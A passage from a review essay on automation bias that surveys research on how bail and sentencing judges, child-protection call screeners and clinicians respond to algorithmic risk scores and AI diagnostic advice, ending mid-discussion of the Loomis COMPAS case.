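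Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) found larger opposite effects in an experiment on sentencing. They randomly gave 340 judges one of four versions of a written case and asked them to choose probation, jail or prison, according to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*. The defendant had committed a drug offence and was at moderate to high risk of re-offending. In some versions he was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and in others he was a computer technician with a degree. Half of the versions included information from a risk assessment, which was the same for the labourer and the technician.

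| | Poorer defendant | More affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison without the risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| Chance of jail or prison with the risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The risk information raised the poorer man's chance of incarceration by about 15 percentage points and lowered the more affluent man's by about the same amount. The average of the two only went from 52.7% to 52.8%, so a court that checked only its overall incarceration rate would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

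Skeem and colleagues think that risk information changed what judges weighed, and so what poverty meant to them. A hard life can partly excuse an offence when judges consider blame, but it may look like a reason to expect another offence when they consider future risk. Skeem and colleagues also raise the possibility that stereotypes led judges to read the same score as a higher risk for the poorer man. The experiment did not separate these two explanations.

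Random assignment makes it likely that the risk information caused the reversal, but the size of the reversal is uncertain. With about 85 judges per version, the 95% interval for the 30-point swing is roughly 10 to 50 points. Skeem and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated the effect. They deliberately wrote a case in which either probation or incarceration was reasonable, and a real judge would also meet the defendant and read a fuller file. The result may also not carry over from sentencing, where blame is a proper consideration, to bail, where defendants have not been convicted.

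### How judges say they use scores

Esthappan's study relies mainly on interviews with 27 judges, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings in the four counties at the time. He also interviewed 46 prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, and observed 50 hours of hearings in one county. He concludes that judges use scores to justify punitive decisions and ignore them when they don't help.

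His examples show selective use. One judge routinely rejected scores she considered too high, such as that of a 62-year-old with a long record who had been caught with a tenth of a gram of crack. She also rejected scores she considered too low. In one hearing, she interrupted a public defender who was citing the defendant's low score and ordered detention, because the case involved a gun with a high-capacity magazine. The score didn't account for weapons, so she may have been using information the tool lacked, but she may also have been reacting to one alarming detail.

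The evidence that scores serve mainly to justify harshness is weaker. In the clearest quoted example of a judge using a score as political cover, the judge was being lenient. He said that when a victim wants someone locked up, he sometimes cites the score and the statute to explain why he won't do it. That fits Albright's explanation better than Esthappan's. Esthappan does give a reason to expect judges to lean towards harshness. Judges feared news reports about someone they had released, but described no similar public reaction when they detained a low-risk person. A judge therefore takes little personal risk by overriding a low score, but more by overriding a high one.

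Most hearings Esthappan observed opened with a standard statement: "The decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment." Judges who then departed from the score habitually began with "despite" and gave a brief reason. The public could easily conclude that the score had guided decisions the judge had reached on other grounds.

Judges came closest to automation bias when they lacked time. One judge said he normally looks for the reasons behind a high score, but jumps to the number in the file when he has just run into court with no preparation. If that is common, judges rely on scores most when they have little chance to check them.

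Interviews can reveal motives that court records don't contain, but they depend on judges noticing and admitting what they do. Green and Chen's participants gave no sign of noticing that a score had changed how they weighed risk. Esthappan acknowledges that his study does not systematically measure how scores affect release decisions.

### Whether selective use is good judgement

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to dramatic events. Esthappan cites the same research as finding that judges overrode scores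 with harsher decisions after police arrested an unrelated released defendant for a violent crime.

Most of those judges relied too little on the score. In Dane County, by contrast, the PSA alone did no better than the judge and probably did worse. The studies used different tools in different courts, so their findings may not conflict. If a score barely separates risky defendants from safe ones, as Danser and colleagues suspect of the PSA, a judge loses little by overriding it.

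Averages also hide differences between judges. *Judging Risk* reports that use of risk assessment at sentencing varies widely among judges even in Virginia, whose tool others have held up as a national model. Some judges could therefore overrely on a score while others in the same court underrely on it. Training all of them to follow the score more closely would help those who override it badly, but would also discourage the few whose overrides improve on it.

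## Child-protection call screeners and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment display incorrect scores. Researchers later recalculated what it should have displayed, so they knew which scores were wrong, which researchers who study judges rarely do. Screeners did not follow the wrong scores blindly. But the fault did not affect families at random, so it is hard to say how much the wrong scores influenced screeners' decisions.

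### From a phone call to a score

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million residents. When someone reports a child to the county's hotline, a call screener recommends whether to send an investigator, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Screeners have a choice only about the other reports, which mostly allege neglect.

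Until August 2016, screeners relied on their own judgement. They could look up county records on everyone named in a report, including past child-protection cases and adults' arrests, but had little guidance on how to use these records. They also never learned what happened to the families afterwards, so they had little chance to improve.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county introduced that month, summarises the records in a single score. Its first version estimated the risk that the county would place a child outside the home and the risk that someone would report the child again. It scored each risk from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score across both risks and all the children in the report, with no explanation. Screeners ran the tool after reading the allegations and the family's records.

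If any child scored 18 or more for placement, the tool also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that only 66% of flagged cases led to an investigation, so staff overrode about a third of the flags.

The county later stopped predicting new reports because high scores could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*. It began using the revised tool in December 2018, a year after the period covered by the studies of the fault.

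### Recovering the correct scores

The fault affected the database searches that supplied the tool with each family's history. Some searches wrongly returned zero, so the tool could score a parent with a record as if they had none. The researchers retrieved the information again, ran the model on it, and compared the recalculated score with the one the screener had seen. The recalculated score is an imperfect correction because some facts, such as which adult was the alleged perpetrator, had changed in the meantime.

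In 2022, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalysed the fault in a working paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, using 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017. The displayed score matched the recalculated one in 22% of them, was too low in 53% and was too high in 24%. Most errors were small, with only 10% of cases off by more than five points, but even a small error could remove a flag.

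| | Flag displayed | No flag displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Recalculated score did not call for a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The tool therefore failed to flag 69% of the cases that it should have flagged, but it wrongly flagged very few.

### Decisions on misjudged families

Suppose the tool correctly displays a 12 for the Adams family and an 18 for the Clark family, but displays a 12 for the Brown family when it should display an 18. A screener who simply followed the tool would treat the Adamses and the Browns alike, and be more likely to investigate the Clarks than either.

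The 2020 paper compares families like the Adamses and the Browns. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. They were distinguishing between families that looked equally risky on the screen. Investigators' findings support their choices. The county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, but for only 15% of the others.

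The 2022 paper compares families like the Browns and the Clarks, who have the same recalculated score. Screeners were more likely to investigate the Browns, even though the tool made them look safer. When the tool's score was too low, the odds of investigation were 1.7 times as high, which would raise a 57% chance to 69%.

This is odd, because a screener who ignored the tool would treat the Browns and Clarks alike, and one who followed it would investigate the Browns less. The most likely explanation is that families like the Browns were at greater risk than even the recalculated score showed. Once investigated, they had 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened. Fogliato and colleagues could also partly predict the size of the error from other facts about a case, so the fault was not random, possibly because a faulty search that returns zero changes a score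 only if the family has a history.

The result is therefore good evidence that screeners didn't blindly obey the score, but it doesn't measure overreliance well. If families like the Browns were at greater risk, screeners who had seen the correct score might have investigated more of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues go too far when they suggest that low scores had no effect on how screeners treated cases that should have been flagged.

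Wrong flags may have had more influence. The 2020 paper reports that 57% of wrongly flagged cases led to an investigation, compared with 66% of all flagged cases, and concludes that screeners were more likely to override a wrong flag. With so few wrongly flagged cases, that gap could easily be due to chance. In the 2022 analysis, wrongly flagged cases had about 2.4 times the odds of being investigated, and investigators were less likely to find that these families needed services. Neither result met the paper's strict significance threshold, but together they hint at automation bias.

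Both papers could be right, because screeners may have resisted wrong flags more than correct ones but still followed some of the wrong ones. The approval rule also worked like a forcing function in reverse, because it interrupted screeners who were about to reject the advice instead of those about to accept it.

Screeners used the tool. After its introduction, the share of cases investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those whose recalculated score warranted a flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. The researchers found no similar shift between 2015 and the first half of 2016. Most of the flags were missing, so they can't explain the rise on their own, but the displayed scores in these cases were usually still high. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the tool may also have drawn more attention to families' histories, much as Green and Chen's scores seemed to make people weigh risk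 more heavily.

### What screeners could check

Besides the score, screeners had the caller's account and access to the county's records, which still held the history that the tool had missed. If the tool counted no earlier reports about a family, for example, a screener could check the records and find four. The online participants who predicted re-arrest had only a short profile.

The fault therefore tested whether screeners could catch wrong inputs, not whether they could recognise a wrong prediction based on correct ones.

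Many of the screeners had also learned the job without the tool, so they knew how to read the records themselves. Screeners seem to have judged individual families well without realising that the tool was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether staff who have always had a score would do as well, and whether an explanation would have helped. An explanation that listed no earlier reports might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the records.

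### Race and poverty

The 2022 paper also compares the share of cases investigated before and after the tool was introduced, and in a hypothetical system that automatically investigates the cases with the highest scores.

| | Before the tool | Screeners with the tool | Tool alone (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
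| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was nine percentage points before and after the tool's introduction, and would have been 15 points if the tool had decided alone. The 15-point figure is based on the displayed scores, many of which were wrong, so it doesn't show how a working tool would have performed. The gap between neighbourhoods fell from five points to one, but the tool had no significant effect on either gap in the fuller statistical model.

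Rittenhouse and colleagues reach a different conclusion from data for 2010 to 2020. They find that the tool narrowed the gap in investigations between Black and white children by 3.3 points, from 11 points before its introduction. It also cut the gap in removals from home within three months by 1.7 points, or nearly half. Most of the change came from high-risk cases, which the tool flags with a default recommendation to investigate. The 2022 paper may have found no change partly because it covers a period when most of those flags were missing. Rittenhouse and colleagues also include the later version of the tool and leave out children who are neither Black nor white. Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool.

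### Recordings of screening meetings

The Allegheny data show what screeners decided but not why. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) used interviews in which workers recalled how they had used scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports and had a score like Allegheny's for a randomly chosen subset.

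Teams in Douglas County discussed each report and reached an initial assessment before looking at the score, which is in effect an answer-first design. In the re-arrest experiment, answering first drew people closer to the score, but in Douglas County a high score changed a decision only twice. In one of those cases, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 it reconsidered some cuts that nobody could fully explain.

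Teams usually explained away a score that surprised them. They argued that it gave too much weight to old events or missed current ones, such as a divorce. Some of these arguments were sound, because the tool did not use the current report. Others were based on mistakes about the tool. For example, one caseworker attributed a low score to a history that contained only a drunk-driving charge, but the tool used no data on parents' criminal records.

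Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that agreed with its decision. Questioning only the scores they disagree with can protect teams from a wrong score that contradicts their judgement, but not from one that agrees with a mistaken decision.

Teams also ignored scores in the middle of the scale. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". But the scale ranks children rather than giving the probability of removal. Even a score of 20 meant only a 35% chance of removal from home within two years, and scores below 9 meant less than 5%. The screen displayed these percentages, but nobody discussed them.

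In the recordings, teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, whereas participants in the re-arrest experiment spent seconds on each case. In one meeting, workers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision "because of the score". Workers sometimes accepted that a family had a high-risk history but saw no reason for a new investigation because social workers were already involved.

Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between the score and the final decision, which they take as further evidence that scores rarely changed minds. But their estimate is compatible with anything from a 60% fall to an 80% rise in the odds of investigation for each ten-point increase in the score. The workers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new.

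### A trial that measured harm to children

A score can be useful even if staff don't follow it. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a tool from the same family in another large Colorado county, which they do not name. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. For a randomly chosen group of households, teams of about five workers could see a score for the risk of removal within two years. The score came without an explanation. Teams looked at it after hearing the full report and recorded it in at least 73% of cases.

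Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records so that the measure wouldn't depend on the agency's own decisions. According to the paper's latest version, from February 2026, access to the score reduced admissions for injuries by 21%, or about 34 per 1,000 children. In the January 2025 version, the estimate was 29%. The new estimate has a p-value of 0.068, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

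The main result is a fall of 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046) in an index that combines injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit. All six measures fell, but none of the declines was significant at the usual level on its own. Grimon and Mills registered the six measures in advance, but not the index. The evidence that the score protected children is therefore encouraging but not firm.

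The score shifted investigations towards children whose hospital records later suggested harm. It didn't lead workers to investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that because the score summarised a family's history, workers had more time to consider how the current allegation fitted it.

Following the score more closely might not have helped workers make better decisions. The score predicts whether a child will be removed from home, but workers must decide whether an investigation would help. Among children with the highest score, 30% had had an investigation in the previous year, so another might have added little. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone, but the trial did not test this directly.

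These results also limit what the Douglas County recordings can show. Grimon and Mills found almost no link between scores and decisions either, yet access to the score seems to have changed which children workers chose to investigate.

The findings on race are less certain. Without the score, workers investigated Black children with low predicted risk far more often than other low-risk children, and with the score this gap largely disappeared. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink, but the change was not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for these differences, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to a software error.

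A newer trial suggests that following the score can also help. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a trial in Northampton County that randomly gave supervisors scores and covered 4,752 reports about children. Supervisors with the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but changed little for other children. New reports of maltreatment fell. Grimon and Mills found no significant fall in new reports, and they consider such reports a poor measure of harm because they depend on who is in contact with the child.

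### One fault in one agency

Wrong advice has had a different effect elsewhere. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland courts, where people sometimes miscalculated the sentence that guidelines recommended. Judges gave violent offenders lighter sentences when the recommendation was too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. In Allegheny County, by contrast, screeners seem to have coped best with scores that were too low. Professional experience therefore doesn't reliably protect against errors in a particular direction.

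The errors behind the Allegheny result were also mostly small, and anyone who looked could find the correct facts. The result gives little reason to expect staff to notice a badly designed model. It does not cover agencies whose screeners have never worked without a score, or agencies that deny screeners access to the underlying records to save time.

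## Clinicians advised by AI

Medical researchers can run controlled experiments, which the fault in Allegheny County was not. They can randomly choose which clinicians receive wrong advice, then compare the clinicians' answers with an established diagnosis. They have also tested forcing functions and explanations on practising clinicians. Neither remedy has reliably helped clinicians reject wrong advice without also losing some of the benefit of right advice.

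### Reading the X-ray first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested an answer-first design with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, who had a median of nine years' experience. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. An AI tool gave each finding a confidence score and red-flagged those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then pressed a button to see the output and could revise their answers.

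The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the image earlier reported it. The rows below on right and wrong advice cover only the findings on which experts should disagree least.

| | Saw the AI at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings reported as present | 71% | 65% |
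| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy over all findings | 91% | 90% |

Answering first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The sample was small, and the four-point advantage when the AI was wrong is smaller than its standard error. The overall accuracy figures also look better than they are, because only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who reported nothing would have been right 93% of the time.

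The AI's influence is clearest in findings close to the 60% cut-off. Radiologists who saw the AI's flags immediately reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. In the answer-first group, the jump was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. That group rarely changed an answer after seeing the flags, so most of its jump probably reflects what was visible on the X-rays. The larger jump in the other group suggests that the flag itself swayed radiologists, beyond the small difference in the AI's confidence. This larger jump came mainly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

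The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output. In the re-arrest experiment, by contrast, people who answered first ended up closer to the score. The radiologists may have kept their answers because they could point to evidence in the image, or because they were reluctant to reopen a finished reading of 33 findings. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. Those who answered first found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. Both groups averaged about three minutes per image.

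Whether radiologists saw the AI's findings at once or only after answering also seemed to affect when they would ask a colleague for a second opinion. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the AI at once wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who answered first. For critical findings the figures were 22% and 9%, with wide margins of error. When radiologist and AI agreed that a finding was present, the pattern reversed, with 1% for those who saw the AI at once and 3% for those who answered first. Radiologists who saw the AI at once apparently took disagreement as a reason to ask and agreement as a reason not to. Having radiologists answer first may therefore protect their independent judgement but make them less likely to seek a useful second opinion when they disagree with the AI.

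It also does little to help when the first answer is wrong and the AI gives the same one. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes research in which AI advice that matched a pathologist's wrong estimate reinforced the error. The child-protection teams in Douglas County likewise never questioned a score that matched their own judgement.

### Heat maps and a biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues published a test of AI explanations in the medical journal *JAMA*. The University of Michigan gives the main results in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases based on real patient records. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

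Participants judged some cases alone and others with an AI model's rating for each cause. Some models were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had deliberately biased others, for example by training one to predict a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations and 231 did not. Each explanation was a coloured heat map over the chest X-ray that marked the areas the model had used. For the model biased by age, the map highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

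The figures in the table are the university's baseline of about 73% plus the changes it reports. The last row also uses Healthcare Dive's report that heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased models.

| | Change in accuracy | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | About 73% |
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | About 76% |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 points | About 77% |
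| Biased model | −11.3 points | About 62% |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.0 points | About 64% |

The heat maps did not help clinicians recognise the biased models. They recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy, which could be due to chance, and came with a gain of 1.5 points when the model was accurate. If clinicians had used the maps to tell accurate models from biased ones, the maps should have helped much more with the biased models. The researchers had expected a partial recovery, according to the trial record in Veeva's *human algorithm interactions for acute respiratory failure diagnosis*.

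This result counts against Fok and Weld's idea that an explanation can reveal a fatal flaw, because a highlighted bone should have looked suspicious in a pneumonia case. However, a heat map shows which area of an image influenced the model, not how the model used it. To catch the bias, a clinician had to notice the bone, realise that the model was estimating age from it, and know that models can make such errors. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of effort and benefit, the map was hard to check, even though it was quick to look at.

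A sentence stating that the patient's age had raised the pneumonia rating would have been easier to understand. The researchers suggested that text might work better than images, but they did not test it.

### Withholding predictions that are wrong

If clinicians can't reliably spot wrong advice, a designer might try to hide that advice from them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians from nine American states and the same three conditions. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI was wrong about at least one condition for three of those six.

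The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. They first had to confirm that they understood this to mean that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition, and that they should judge for themselves. The table covers the conditions the AI got wrong and a few it got right, for which the researchers also withheld the predictions to imitate an imperfect system.

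| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave treatment the patient did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to give more unnecessary treatment and to miss more needed treatment. Withholding those predictions eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatment but did not reduce missed treatment. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. Alternatively, the conditions for which the AI gave a prediction may have come to mind more easily. For acute respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving one unnecessarily, so withholding predictions could still be a bad tradeoff even though it partly restores accuracy.

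Jabbour and colleagues compared each version with the cases that clinicians had treated alone. They report no direct test of the five-point difference between showing and withholding wrong predictions, so the benefit of withholding is uncertain. They also used the patients' confirmed diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A system in clinical use would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and would miss some.

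The experiment is relevant to Buçinca and colleagues' proposal to interrupt people only when the AI is uncertain, because clinicians seem to have treated the interruption as information about the patient, even after confirming in writing that it wasn't.

### Wrong advice from language models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out in *Trust or Verify?* to measure how far physicians accept wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT-4o. The results, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, come from 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

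Reviewers scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some wrong ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. If the errors did not affect scores in the three cases where the advice was sound, they lowered scores by about 28 points in each of the others.

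Training did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 physicians, also trained everyone. Both groups in the trial of 44 had ChatGPT's recommendations, so the result doesn't show whether physicians with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have without any.

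A warning has had better results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which were deliberately wrong in three of the cases. Half of the physicians were told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and saw a traffic light with an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

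The warning didn't require physicians to pause or give their own answer first, so it was not a forcing function in the strict sense. Physicians could use it to decide where to direct their effort, which a fixed delay doesn't allow. The trial doesn't show which part of the warning helped. It may also overstate how well the traffic light works, because the researchers planted the errors and other models were likely to disagree with those errors. When language models make mistakes on their own, they may make the same ones, and the light would then stay green.

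In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

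| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five (first on the list) | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

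Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians to identify GPT-4's errors. Their figures give little support for this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none. The radiologists who saw the reasoning did better partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, and partly because they were somewhat more willing to follow it when it was right. Their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the output was correct. But the reasoning had no significant effect in cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

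The list of five diagnoses did worst, which is surprising because considering alternatives is a standard defence against misdiagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a ready-made list looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else. With the forcing functions developed in medicine, doctors have to produce or exclude the alternatives themselves. GPT-4's mistakes varied between formats, so the rates at which radiologists followed them are not fully comparable.

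The timing of advice also matters with language models. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement, particularly when they first saw a language model's explanation. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones barely helped. Both findings fit the results for the veterinary radiologists, on whom late advice had little effect of any kind.

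Physicians can also ignore a language model that would have helped them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with access to a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who lacked access.

### How much experience protects

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which gives the clearest figures on experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious each image looked, with a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

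| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of the images wrong. A hospital that tested its staff only with accurate advice would miss this difference.

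The drop in each row combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so it overstates the harm. Still, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which incorrect prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. It also cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who wrote all the advice themselves and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of the label, which suggests that some overreliance on AI is ordinary deference to a second opinion.

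Other studies mostly agree that experience helps. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a computer gave a different one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment on withheld predictions, wrong advice lowered treatment accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter. The experiment was too small to test this difference properly.

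Familiarity with AI also seems to matter. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before lost 9 points when the AI was wrong and regained all 9 when it withheld its prediction. Clinicians who were new to these tools lost 12 points and regained only 3. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so their greater resistance to the AI's errors may have come from medical knowledge rather than familiarity with AI.

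Some reviewers think that experiments with laypeople exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all tested professionals on tasks from their own work, and three of the nine used similar conditions and found much weaker evidence of bias. The larger effects described above show that this pattern has exceptions, at least when researchers supply many more errors than a working tool would make.

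Written cases also carry no risk of patient harm or a malpractice claim. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, so the physicians with the chatbot were evidently not copying its assessments wholesale. That test would probably miss an occasional wrong diagnosis that a busy doctor accepted.

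### From diagnosis to prediction

Jabbour and colleagues' AI rated each condition from 0 to 100, much like a risk score, but the conditions were ones the patient already had or didn't have. Further tests can often show whether a patient with acute respiratory failure has pneumonia, but they can't show whether a defendant will be re-arrested. Medicine also has scores for future events, such as readmission to hospital. A doctor who reads one is in much the same position as a bail judge, and none of the experiments above tested that situation.

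Even in diagnosis, the right answer may be a matter of opinion. The experts who labelled the dogs' X-rays agreed only weakly with one another, so some of the AI flags that counted as wrong may have been right.

The rates at which clinicians followed wrong diagnoses can't serve as estimates of how often judges or caseworkers follow wrong risk scores. A risk score gives a probability, and a single outcome doesn't show whether a probability was wrong.

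There is also little reason to expect judges to hold to a first estimate as firmly as the veterinary radiologists did, because a defendant's file contains nothing as decisive as a visible fracture. The traffic light would lose much of its value too, because disagreement among three risk models shows only that the estimate is uncertain, whereas three language models can find contradictions between a diagnosis and the patient's symptoms.

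The response to flags is more likely to carry over to judges, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone can check the answer. If trained radiologists react very differently to an AI confidence of 60% than to one of 59%, judges may also react very differently when a label changes from "moderate" to "high", even though the risk has barely changed. Showing the probability beside the label may not prevent this, since the radiologists could also see the AI's exact confidence.

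Agencies that plan to hide unreliable scores should also consider the missed treatments. If a caseworker sees no score because a family's records are incomplete, the caseworker may take the missing score as a sign of low risk. The agency could check for this by comparing decisions on such families with decisions staff make without the tool.

The failure of the heat maps suggests that listing the reasons for a risk score may not be enough for people to recognise bias. A judge may see that a defendant's address raised the score without realising that the address partly reflects race or where police patrol. To recognise the bias, the judge would need to know what a sound model should leave out.

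## Who answers for a decision informed by a score

Courts and legislators mostly deal with the risk of a bad score by keeping a person in charge of the decision. That person is supposed to catch the score's errors and answer for the result. But if people often can't catch the errors, it is less clear that they should take the blame.

### Loomis and the COMPAS report

The leading American case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool that Vaccaro and Waldo used in their experiments. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the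 seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis argued that using the score had violated his right to due process. He could not test its accuracy, because the developer, Northpointe, treats the way COMPAS weighs its factors as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described a group of similar offenders and not him, and that it took his gender into account.

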